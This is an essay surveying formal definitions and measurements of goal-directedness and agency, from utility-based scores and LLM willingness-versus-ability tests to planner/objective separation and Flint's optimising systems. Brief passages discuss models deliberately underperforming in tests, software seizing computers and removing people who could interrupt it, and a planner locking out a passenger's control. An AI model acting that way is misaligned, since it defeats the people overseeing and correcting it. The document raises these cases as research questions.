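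This correction matters for the rock if we again pretend that it can move towards the cheese, move away from it or stay put. The rock always stays, so it never gets the cheese. The most random policy that never gets the cheese stays with probability 1/2 and moves away with probability 1/2. A uniform guess gives staying a probability of 1/3, so the rock scores ln(1/2 ÷ 1/3) = ln 1.5 = 0.41. A mouse that approaches the cheese with probability 0.8 and takes each of the other two actions with probability 0.1 scores only slightly more, at 0.46. The correction changes the rock's score to −0.41, so it at least counts as avoiding the cheese rather than seeking it.

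A working thermostat scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse, if the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and utility is higher when the temperature moves towards the setting. Orseau and colleagues would also ask whether a simple mechanical rule predicts the thermostat equally well. This measure compares the goal only with a uniform guess, so any reliable regulator gets the maximum score.

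### When nobody knows the goal

Often we have no particular utility function in mind. We might suspect that a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues choose *target variables*, such as the users' preferences, and take the highest score that any utility function of those variables achieves. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to try: one that favours getting it, one that favours not getting it, and one that is indifferent.

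The measure again counts too many things as goal-directed if the targets include both the system's actions and what it observed before acting. The candidate goals then include the indicator function from Shah's construction. That function makes the robot's policy, which was chosen by coin tosses, uniquely optimal, so each twitch, left or right, scores the full 0.69 nats. The same construction gives every deterministic policy the top score.

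The same problem arises for policies that act partly at random. Suppose a robot twitches left with probability 0.6, whatever it observes. If we set the utility of each action to the logarithm of its probability and β to 1, the model reproduces the robot's policy exactly. The score is 0.02, the entropy of a fair coin minus the entropy of the robot's policy. For a single decision, a goal-directedness score with unrestricted utility functions therefore only measures how predictable the policy is.

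The choice of target variables is therefore the main way to rule out trivial goals. MacDermott and colleagues recommend leaving actions out of these variables, and note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful. They mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative.

Leaving actions out of a utility function doesn't always stop it from simply rewarding whatever the system does. If a mouse lives on a ring of three squares, its next square shows whether it moved or stayed, so a utility function over the whole sequence of squares can reward exactly the route the mouse takes. To prevent this, the function must also give each square a fixed value that doesn't depend on the rest of the route. A system may also be aiming at something we didn't think to include among the possible goals, so a low score shows only that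 we lack evidence of a goal.

The paper also proves that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. Suppose a mouse can affect Friday's meal only by where it is on Thursday. We can give each place a utility equal to the expected value of the meal it leads to, and this function predicts the mouse's behaviour exactly as well as the utility of the meal does. This means we don't have to wait until Friday for evidence, but we can't tell from the score whether the mouse wants to be in that place for its own sake.

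### Experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a four-by-ten grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between the two corners, and the wind has a 0.3 probability of pushing the agent one square further up than it intended. The agent earns 10 for each step in the goal square, −10 for each step on the cliff and −1 for each step anywhere else. The researchers used the measure to score policies with respect to this reward, then used a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that gave the highest score.

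In one experiment they enlarged the goal region and scored the optimal policy for each version:

| Length of goal region | Score for the actual reward | Highest score the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward fell by about half as the goal became easier to reach, because more policies then do well and doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at the goal. The search kept finding high scores because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the actual reward does. In the first row, the search should have found at least 37.8, since the actual reward is a function of the squares. It found less because it can get stuck before reaching the highest score, so the paper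 treats its results as lower bounds.

In the other experiment, the agent took a random action with probability ε and an optimal one otherwise. The policy scored 2.4 for the actual reward when ε was 0.1, 0.20 when it was 0.5, and almost nothing when it was 0.9. The highest scores the search found for any function were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09 respectively. The scores should fall as the agent becomes more random, and they do, but 2.4 is surprisingly low for a policy that takes an optimal action at least nine-tenths of the time. This is probably because the model assigns much lower probability to mistakes that lose a lot of reward than to minor ones, whereas this agent is as likely to step towards the cliff as to take a harmless wrong turn. With ε at 0.1, the search found a function that scored more than ten times as high as the reward the agent was mostly optimising, so the best-fitting goal need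 not be the one that produced the behaviour.

The score also depends on which situations the system gets into. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of their time in different parts of the grid and get very different scores.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard think not. Some of their objections concern extreme cases, such as a mouse in a maze without cheese, which they take to show that the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. The third result above answers this, because the mouse scores 0 for cheese whatever it does. The same result covers their example of a stone that craves cheese but cannot move. They concede that the result may answer these objections, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available in the maze, so all behaviours are still equally goal-directed.

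That is true, but both score zero, and zero means no evidence. The objection is stronger if it is that the measure misses real goals, since a hungry mouse that searches every corner of the empty maze presumably does want cheese. The obvious remedy is to include some mazes with cheese, where the searching mouse will do better than the wanderer.

In another of their cases, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the zero-influence result helps depends on how we model the situation. The result applies only if no causal path leads from the mouse's decision to whatever determines its utility. If going left and going right lead to different states with the same utility, there is such a path. But the definition still gives 0, because all policies have the same expected utility and the most random of them is uniform.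 The mouse can score more than 0 only if the utility function also depends on its route, which would make it a different goal.

How finely to specify a goal is a harder question. A tennis player, for example, may want to win or to win by a certain margin. Suppose a mouse finds cheddar in half the trials and brie in the other half, always goes to the cheddar, and moves at random when there is brie. Its behaviour scores 0.13 for the goal of getting cheese and 0.35 for the goal of getting cheddar. A mouse that always goes to both scores 0.69 for cheese and 0.35 for cheddar. If there is only ever cheddar, the two goals get identical scores. So we can test any particular distinction, but only by creating situations in which it matters, and the possible distinctions are endless. CliffWorld has the same problem, since a policy that was optimal for a long goal region seemed to aim at a shorter one.

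Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice that move at the same time, each responding to the other. Their decisions form a loop, but the measure relies on a causal diagram without loops. If the mice are competing, one that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. Game theory can handle such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. One possible reply is to split time into short steps, so that each mouse responds only to the other's previous move, and to treat one mouse's policy as part of the other's environment. This removes the loop and avoids having to solve the game, but the score then holds only against that opponent, and if the opponent learns, we have to measure again.

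Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a score shows only how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. They would study how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations with many agents instead of trying to detect goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers the worry that attributing goals is mere interpretation by noting that the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. This seems right, since anyone who calculates the first mouse's score will get 0.19 once we have fixed the utility function, the available actions and the environment. But the score depends on those choices, which determined whether the rock scored 0, 0.41 or −0.41. Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state the assumptions.

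*Math for AI safety* (2026) treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" for AI systems as work still to be done. In the meantime, it recommends measuring a system's *time horizon*, the greatest task difficulty at which the system succeeds about half the time. But a success rate alone doesn't show whether a system failed a task because it was unable to do it or because it wasn't trying.

### Willingness and ability in language models

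Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal" and measure it as

G = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose choosing blocks at random gives a tower 15 cm high on average, and the model builds one of 17 cm but could build one of 17.5 cm with full use of its abilities. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15)/(17.5 − 15), or 0.8. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

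R* is hard to find. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that divide into parts and tested each part separately. In one task, a model was given three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers added its errors from that test to the true block heights in 10,000 simulations, and each time chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. R* was the average height of the resulting towers.

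Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions the model also had to build the towers. In these versions, one action in five went wrong at random, and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted the model. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

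Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again. It went ahead without doing so, and its towers were worse than they could have been.

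The scores depended on more than performance. No model built the two towers perfectly when actions could go wrong, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high because they built as well as they did in the separate tests. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building when that was all they had to do, but no better than the others in the full task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though not to the level its abilities allowed, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

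In a comment headed *GDM paper*, the AI researcher Thomas Kwa put the scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at over 95% and GPT-4's at over 70%. Kwa thinks the measure could help detect models that deliberately underperform in tests, but considers these tasks already too easy to show whether later models are more goal-directed.

A model could also score low because it lacks an ability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how language-model agents fail, finds that agents that get most steps of a task right often still fail the whole task. Combining skills may itself be a skill, which testing the parts separately would miss. Everitt and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that they nearly always had the right idea of how to proceed, although for some tasks this took a hint in the prompt. They also led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one by one in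 a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they tackled the whole task unaided, so the length of the conversation wasn't the main problem. The missing measurements are the best evidence that the models were unwilling, since a model that has just measured a block once can clearly measure it again. Even so, developers may have trained the models to be brief and finish promptly, in which case the models skipped measurements to serve another goal.

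Taking account of ability doesn't deal with cases like the stone, though Rajcic and Søgaard suggest it might. If we compare a stone with a random policy that also can't move, the formula gives 0/0. If the random policy can move and gets a different result, R equals R* and the stone scores 1, because it makes full use of the abilities it has. The measure works for systems that we already know can act on instructions, but we can't use it to identify them.

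Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the models later chose between two tasks in separate sessions, the ones they consistently chose had ratings 12 points higher on average. The ratings also correlated with the quality of the work, as judged by another language model, at between 0.33 and 0.41. But the ratings partly reflected how well the models thought they could do the tasks, so the correlation doesn't separate willingness from ability. Changing the prompt is a better test, because the task stays the same. Calling a task meaningless reliably reduced both effort and quality, though a model might take this as permission to give a short answer. Encouragement and offers of money had mixed effects.

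A model may also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B found its way to a goal square on grids it could see in full. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

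The researchers then added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When there was no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

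They also used the model's internal activations to estimate where it represented itself and the goal on the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on this reconstructed one, so many of the failures may have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. However, the reconstructions were rough, and across all its moves the model followed the best route on the real grid more closely than the best route on the reconstructed one.

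## Separating the optimiser from its objective

Separating a system's willingness from its ability requires assuming that its behaviour has two sources, an objective and something that turns the objective into action. The usual way to make this exact is to define a *planner* P as a function that takes an objective U and returns a policy, P(U). For example, P could be a program that plays noughts and crosses by looking ahead. If U assigns 1 to a win and −1 to a loss, P(U) plays to win. If we swap the two numbers, the same program plays just as skilfully to lose.

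A planner may find the best policy for every objective, make a mistake on every tenth move, or ignore the objective it is given. P accounts for all of the system's competence and biases, separately from its objective, U.

### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who calls a system "an optimiser with objective U" may be making a claim about description, history or structure:

- Description: an observer can write the system's policy as P(U) for some planner P.
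- History: a designer or user supplied U from outside.
- Structure: one part of the system holds U, and another part reads it and works out what to do.

The wiki page *Comparison of terms related to agency* similarly separates the questions of whether we can model a thing as having a utility function, whether the thing searches through possible answers, and whether an optimisation process produced it.

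The claim about description is true of everything, including a rock. A satnav fits all three claims, because the driver types in a destination and a memory cell stores it. The lookup table that copies an expert program at noughts and crosses fits only two, because the program's author supplied winning as the objective but no part of the table stores it. A network trained by reward can also fit only two, since its designers may use the reward function only during training. Nobody supplied the mouse's objective of getting cheese, and it takes neuroscience to find out whether part of its brain stores that objective.

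The differences affect what we can predict. If a memory cell holds the destination, we can change the destination and expect equally competent driving to the new one. We can't predict this just because an observer can write down P(U).

### What one policy does not reveal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) shows that an observer can't work out what a person wants from behaviour alone, even if the observer knows everything about that behaviour. People make systematic mistakes, so the observer has to infer both the person's reward function R and the planner p that maps R to a policy. The paper assumes that the observer already knows the environment and the person's whole policy, and can therefore predict every action. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy if p(R) equals it.

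Behaviour cannot rule out any reward function, because every reward function is compatible with a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward function it is given. Very different pairs of planner and reward function can therefore produce the same behaviour. For example, the mouse on the ice goes right because the cheese is probably there, but it would also go right if it had a reward function for avoiding cheese and a planner that minimises reward.

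| Planner | Reward for getting the cheese | Why the mouse goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best action | 1 | Right is worth 0.70 and left 0.30 |
| Takes the worst action | −1 | Right is worth −0.70 and left −0.30 |
| Goes right whatever the rewards are | 0 | It always does |

We can describe a mouse that seeks out cheese as a rational mouse that likes cheese, or as an anti-rational mouse that hates cheese and is very bad at avoiding it. We can describe any system in both ways. Suppose a planner p turns a reward function R into a policy, and define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then −p with the reward −R produces exactly the same policy as p with R. Watching the system in more environments doesn't help us tell the two descriptions apart, because we can reverse both signs in every environment.

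An assistant that chose the wrong pair would take the mouse's cheese away. Mindermann and Armstrong draw on an earlier theorem to show that any policy the assistant follows loses, under some reward function, at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function. Since behaviour is consistent with every reward function, the assistant can't rule that one out.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Brevity did, after all, help to separate the chess program from the rock. But Mindermann and Armstrong argue that brevity doesn't select the intended pair, where simplicity means description complexity:

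1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward function, which takes very little extra code.
2. Anyone who has the policy can turn it into a degenerate pair with very little extra code. One such pair is the planner that ignores its input, together with a reward of 0. Another is a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, together with Shah's indicator function.
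3. So the degenerate pairs are at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair, whatever that is.
4. Reversing both signs also takes very little code, so the intended pair and its anti-rational twin are about equally long.

This doesn't contradict the earlier argument from brevity, as a chess program shows. The shortest description of its policy may well be "search for moves that lead to a win". The degenerate planner is then "ignore the input and search for moves that lead to a win", which is hardly longer. The goal is still there, but it now counts as part of the planner. We can therefore use simplicity to find the short program and still not know which part of it to call the objective.

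Mindermann and Armstrong also think that the pair we would consider reasonable for a human is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to contain the exact size of every bias. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures and people, and with the order of the questions. With the usual weighting, a pair that is 20 bits longer gets about a millionth of the weight, so even a modest difference in length would be decisive.

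This part of the argument is a conjecture, supported mostly by the fact that nobody has found a short recipe. The argument about signs is much firmer. It depends on the programming language, as description lengths always do, but in any ordinary language two minus signs add almost nothing to the length.

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that no observation can supply them. People evidently share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want. Simple assumptions may be enough. Choosing between a pair and its anti-rational counterpart takes one bit of information, which we could get by assuming that the mouse does better than chance at getting what it wants. Choosing one pair from a million takes 20 bits.

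Armstrong's *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019) argues that a superintelligent AI could predict human behaviour perfectly and conclude, without being wrong, that humans are fully rational. It could do this by treating every human mistake as part of the reward function.

Kosoy is more optimistic, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) outlines a hypothetical method by which an AI would reliably learn its user's values and act on them. Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence rules out the degenerate pairs. If the mouse hated cheese, every other policy would serve its goal at least as well, including very simple ones, so its behaviour would show no intelligence by this measure. The same is true if the reward is always 0, and an indicator function is too long to help. But the measure rules out these pairs by counting only goals that the system serves well, which is a normative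 assumption, though a very natural one.

### Why a thousand destinations tell more than one

We learn more about a system if we can see what it does with different objectives. Suppose a district has 1,000 places with three roads meeting at each, and a driver always heads for the station. The driver's policy is a list of 999 entries, one for each place other than the station. Each entry is one of three roads, which takes about 1.6 bits to specify, so the whole list takes about 1,600 bits.

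We could also describe the driver as a route planner with the station as its objective, but that description has to include a map. If each of the 1,500 roads takes about 30 bits (for the places at either end and the length), the map takes 45,000 bits. A program that searches it for the shortest route might take another 2,000. For this one driver, the list is much shorter.

If the driver may be going anywhere, the table needs an entry for every pair of a starting place and a destination. That makes 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 entries, or about 1.6 million bits. The route planner still needs only its 47,000 bits, plus 10 bits to name each destination. It is the shorter description once there are about thirty destinations to cover, or two if we already have the map.

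The route planner is also easier to update. Adding a place to the table means filling in 2,000 new entries, and correcting some of the old ones if the new place opens up a short cut. The map needs only a few new roads, and the planner can then find a route to the new place from anywhere, even though nobody has worked one out before.

A family of policies can also help show whether a quirk depends on the goal. If the driver avoids the tunnel on the way to the station, the best route may not go through it. If the driver avoids it on the way to every destination, even when this makes the journey longer, the aversion doesn't depend on the destination. We might model it as a bias in the planner or as a standing dislike of tunnels in the objective, and the routes alone can't show which is correct.

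Some of Mindermann and Armstrong's ambiguity disappears here, because a planner that ignores its input returns the same policy for every objective and so can't account for a driver who goes to different places. But we can still reverse the signs by supposing that the driver wants to avoid each destination and always fails. The greedy planner also remains possible, and it is a bigger problem.

### A dial for every behaviour

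The rationalisation argument also applies to planners, which map objectives to policies. Suppose a robot has a dial with ten settings, each of which selects a different table of twitches generated by coin tosses. Let π_d be the policy that the robot follows at setting d, and let the objective U_d be the indicator function for that policy. The greedy planner then satisfies P(U_d) = π_d for all ten settings, so the robot is formally a planner that can pursue any of ten objectives. A music box with ten tunes also qualifies if we define its objective at each setting as playing that tune exactly as it does.

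The trick works because we infer each objective from the behaviour it was supposed to explain. To prevent this, we have to state the objectives before we look at the behaviour. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah lets "human well-being" count as a goal but not "the particular policy <x>", and objectives on a dial need the same restriction. For example, we write down "reach the station by the shortest route", enter it, and see where the car goes. The greedy planner is no use here because it considers only the next step. If only arriving at the station earns a reward, it has no basis for choosing between roads until it is one road away.

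Stating the objective in advance also lets us tell whether a system is pursuing that objective or its opposite. We have decided that entering "station" in a satnav means going to the station, so if the car drives as far from it as the roads allow, we can say that the planner is doing the opposite of what we asked. We can say this because a satnav has a place to enter an objective, and we choose what the entries mean. An animal such as a mouse has no such input. The nearest equivalent is to alter the mouse itself, and some definitions of agency rely on changes of that kind.

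Requiring independent objectives still doesn't rule out the full table of 999,000 entries, which gives the shortest route to whichever of the 1,000 places we name beforehand. The table fails only when we ask for a route to a 1,001st place. So a planner must also handle objectives that nobody prepared it for. The best way to check this is to choose the test objectives at random after the builder has finished. A table that covers half of all possible requests has about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten such tests.

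Any planner can handle only some objectives. A route planner whose map doesn't include heights can't find the least hilly route, and it can't act on a request to make the passenger happy. So we have to specify the range of objectives when we say that a system separates its optimiser from its objective. A satnav's range might be every place on any map it can read, which is large but not very varied. A thermostat's range is the temperatures on its dial. The thermostat can meet both conditions within that range, since its rule (heat if the room is colder than the setting) works for a temperature nobody has chosen before.

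### Solving a problem and changing the world

A system can pass these tests and still do nothing. A satnav finds the way to the station and then stays on the dashboard.

*Two senses of “optimizer”* (Skalse, 2019) distinguishes programs that solve optimisation problems from systems that push their environment in some direction. A linear-program solver, for instance, might find the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient. If we connected its output to a robot's motors, we would have no reason to expect the robot to push the world in any particular direction, unless we made the connection in an especially clever way. A simple reinforcement learner, by contrast, learns to steer its environment reliably, using a table of how well each action has worked in each state. Skalse says it runs no internal optimisation algorithm, although picking the largest number in a row of the table could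 count as a very small one.

Skalse disputes an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about software that only answers questions. Bostrom argued that if such software planned its own search cleverly enough, it might start by acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who could interrupt it. Skalse objects that Bostrom doesn't explain the jump from solving problems to acting on the world. One computer may solve enormous linear programs very fast, while another solves them and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The second isn't a more powerful version of the first, and may even be worse at linear programs.

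One commenter insisted that every solver acts on the world, since a real computer has to rearrange matter to reach an answer. That is true, but a system can affect something without optimising it, as a computer does when it warms the room.

A second commenter made a better objection by describing how the jump could happen. Suppose the software searches for the program that will produce the answer soonest, as measured by the clock. The winning program might use the computer's circuits to send radio signals to a nearby router and order faster hardware over the internet. The software would then be changing the world in order to solve its problem. The commenter also noted that this wouldn't happen if the software scored programs by a fixed estimate of their speed instead of by actual time. So whether a solver starts to act on the world depends on what its objective refers to, not only on how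 powerful it is.

Shah suggested that the difference lies in whether the optimiser knows about its environment. If someone described how the world works in a logical formula and asked a powerful solver which actions would achieve a goal, the solver would look like something that acts on the world. Another reader asked about a solver that finds the plan but doesn't carry it out, and Shah was inclined to class that one as a mere solver. This seems right, because although a planner's knowledge determines what its plans are about, a plan has no effect until something carries it out.

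Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) draws a related distinction between two kinds of process. A *selection* process can try any option, find out how good it is, and try another, and only the final choice matters. A *control* process gets one attempt, as when a heat-seeking missile flies a single path and every turn affects where it can go next. We can measure a selection process's success by comparing its choice with a random option from the same set. To do the same for the missile, we first have to decide which other paths it could have taken and which of those count as unguided. We may also have to guess its objective, because a controller need not store one.

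Selection and control often occur together. The best way anyone knows to build a powerful controller is to put a selection process inside it. A chess program searches through many moves, then makes one that it can't take back. Its search uses an exact model of the game, but most controllers have to rely on a less accurate model. A robot that flawlessly searches a wrong map is good at selection but bad at control. A selection process can also produce a controller, as natural selection produced the mouse.

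Demski is unsure where the line between selection and control falls. Perhaps only the end result counts in selection, while every step counts in control. By that test natural selection would seem to be control, since the animals it works on really live and die, but Demski still classes it as selection. The two terms may be better understood as ways of analysing a system than as kinds of system.

The plant is Demski's most useful example for defining agency. It has no apparent stored target and doesn't search through options, yet it achieves complicated goals in complicated surroundings. Demski thinks controllers become agent-like at some point before they contain a search. If so, a clean separation between planner and objective isn't necessary for agency, and the satnav example suggests it isn't sufficient either.

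### Planning for someone else's goal

An agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan, and the means to carry out its plans. One person usually has all four, but people also divide them among themselves. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goals, which are the patient's. A life coach supplies only planning. Someone who hires a web designer sets the broader purpose and leaves the designer to deal with problems that come up.

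Planning for a goal doesn't require having it. A homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to commit a burglary. Good advisers set their own interests aside, though clients sensibly worry that some don't. Similarly, it may be difficult to build a strong general planner without also giving it some goal of its own, which would distort its plans.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, rely on a similar separation. They say agency has three "pillars", each a matter of degree: intelligence, goal-directedness, and *affordances*, the range of things a system can do. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent and want a great deal, but has no affordances. They define a goal-directed agent as one that "breaks an a priori symmetry by preferring one environmental outcome to another". A chess program is goal-directed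 because it prefers winning to losing, when it could just as well have preferred the opposite.

This definition fits the planner well. The noughts-and-crosses program will play to win or to lose, depending on which numbers we give it, so the planner alone has no preference between them. It prefers one only when someone supplies U. However, the definition doesn't explain what a preference is, and if staying put counts as a preference, a rock has one too. The definition therefore needs one of the other accounts of goals to explain what counts as a preference.

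Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no goal, but that one which artificially gives double weight to one class does have a preference. The second classifier is biased, but it does nothing to bring about more cases of the class it favours. If this bias counted as goal-directedness, the term would cover many things that have nothing to do with acting.

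Bengio and colleagues use the separation to propose a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the probability of various answers to a question, without acting on the world or having goals for it. They also explain how a user could turn it into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly queries it about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and feeds back the result. The question-answering system doesn't change, but the program keeps a record of the goal from one step to the next, which they consider necessary for goal-directedness.

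So a planner that answers a single request is not much of an agent, but the same planner in a loop that pursues the request is part of one. It makes little difference whether the goal came from somebody else. A self-driving car heading for the station will go round a closed road whether a passenger typed in the destination or the car somehow chose it, and we can predict the detour from the goal in either case.

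It is less clear how much it matters who carries out the plan. Shah points to Google Maps, which plans competently but leaves the driving to people and pursues no goals of its own. Kosoy replies that Google Maps works within a model that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent planner would build its own model of the world, and any good model would show that resources and influence are useful for most goals. Kosoy also argues that someone who blindly follows a plan they can't understand has become an extension of the machine, and that someone who can understand the plan might as well let the machine carry it out.

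Kosoy's point about blind obedience seems right, but a person who checks the plan can still refuse it, and the machine's search may not include the dangerous options. A chess program doesn't defend its power supply, because its search includes only chess moves. If a car's planner considers only roads, it will never propose locking the touchscreen so that the passenger can't change the destination. A planner that considered every action open to the car might propose that, even though its only goal would be to reach the destination the passenger typed in.

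## Agents as systems that can be given a different goal

Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* suggests that *retargetability* may help to distinguish agents from other systems. A system is retargetable if a small change to the system itself can give it a different goal. For example, a passenger can send a self-driving car somewhere else by changing a few numbers in its memory, whereas a ball rolling into a valley will settle somewhere else only if someone reshapes the valley. Any small change to the system counts, so the test also applies to systems with no place to enter a goal.

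### Systems that return to a target

Flint first defines a broader class, *optimising systems*. An optimising system tends to move from any configuration in a wide set, the *basin of attraction*, into a smaller *target set*, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system is the whole arrangement, such as builders and the house they are building.

One example of an optimising system is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting a guess to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program continues from the new number and still reaches 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. A nudged satellite stays in its new orbit, and billiard balls come to rest somewhere different if someone moves one of them, so neither is an optimising system.

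Flint compares optimising systems on three measures. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can recover from, and how large they can be. *Duality* is how clearly we can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it works on. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change to the system would produce another optimising system with a different target set. These measures apply easily to the thermostat, though Flint doesn't work through that example.

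| System | Recovers from a disturbance? | Separate optimiser? | New target after a small change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes, if someone moves it | No | No |
| Tree | Yes, even if someone cuts it down to the base | No | Only if the genes change in all its cells |
| Thermostat and room | Yes, if someone opens a window for a while | Yes | Yes, by turning the dial |
| Robot moving a vase | Yes, if someone moves the vase | Yes | Yes, by changing a few memory cells |
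| Rock in a box | No | No | No |

For Flint, a tree is an optimising system but not an agent. It grows towards its full size despite many kinds of damage, but no part of it does the optimising for the rest. A robot that carries a ball to the lowest point is an agent. Flipping one sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point just as reliably. Flint says only that changes of this kind "may point to a concept with some similarity to that of an agent".

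### How small is a small target?

An observer can always say that a system's target was wherever it ended up. *Defining optimization* compares this to finding a utility function that fits any sequence of choices. Flint answers that most systems end up somewhere else when disturbed. But an observer could include all those places in the target set, so the definition has to require the target set to be small, and several readers asked what "small" means.

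Richard Ngo's example is a rock in a box. If we move the rock out of the box, in an otherwise empty universe, it stays where we put it. No position is a better target than any other, so the target set is as large as the basin, and Flint agrees that the degree of optimisation is zero. One measure of this is the logarithm of the ratio of the basin's size to the target set's size. If a ball can start in any of 1,000 positions and always ends up in one of 10, the result is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. For the rock, the two sets are the same size, so the result is log₂ 1, or 0.

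The number of bits depends on what we count as part of the configuration. One reader imagined adding dummy dimensions that always go to zero. For example, if we attach ten switches to the valley, with a spring that turns them all off, the basin becomes 1,024 times as large and the target set stays the same size. The ball and switches now score 16.6 bits, although the ball rolls as before.

A hot metal bar causes a similar problem. However the heat is distributed at first, the bar ends up at an even temperature, which looks like a small target. Flint excludes cases like this by counting arrangements of atoms. Nearly all of them have an even temperature, so the target set is almost as large as the basin. But Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that a ball rolling downhill also ends in the more common kind of arrangement. Its energy turns into heat, and there are vastly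 more ways for atoms to vibrate than for the ball to be moving. So Flint can't easily include the ball while excluding the bar, because both are excluded if we count arrangements of atoms and included if we count positions and temperatures.

Counting the metal bar as an optimising system is not a serious problem, because Flint accepts that such a system needn't resemble an agent. Excluding real agents would be worse. One reader described a highly capable AI that wants only to keep a chess set in its present position, and stops caring once anyone moves a piece. Its target set is identical to its basin, as with the rock, yet it might do a great deal to stop people from entering the room. Ngo gives the example of an agent that wants to travel as fast as possible. This agent has no target set, because it tries to go faster whatever its speed.

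Ngo and others would replace the target set with a utility function that tends to increase. This change covers the traveller, but Flint worries that for every system there will then be some utility function that fits it, which brings back the problem of rationalisation.

### Robustness and retargetability in the Game of Life

Krakovna and Kumar defined two of Flint's measures more precisely in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*. Conway's Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives only if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life only if exactly three are. These rules produce still patterns, *gliders* that travel diagonally, and *glider guns* that fire gliders forever.

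In this setting an agent is just a finite pattern p, made of the same cells as its surroundings. A context c is a board with a hole in it, and c(p) is that board with p in the hole. A property P is a set of boards. The two definitions are then:

- p is *robust* for P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the board that starts as c(p) eventually reaches P.
- p is *retargetable* for a set of properties if there is a single set of contexts C such that, for each property P in the set, some small change to p gives a pattern that is robust for P within C.

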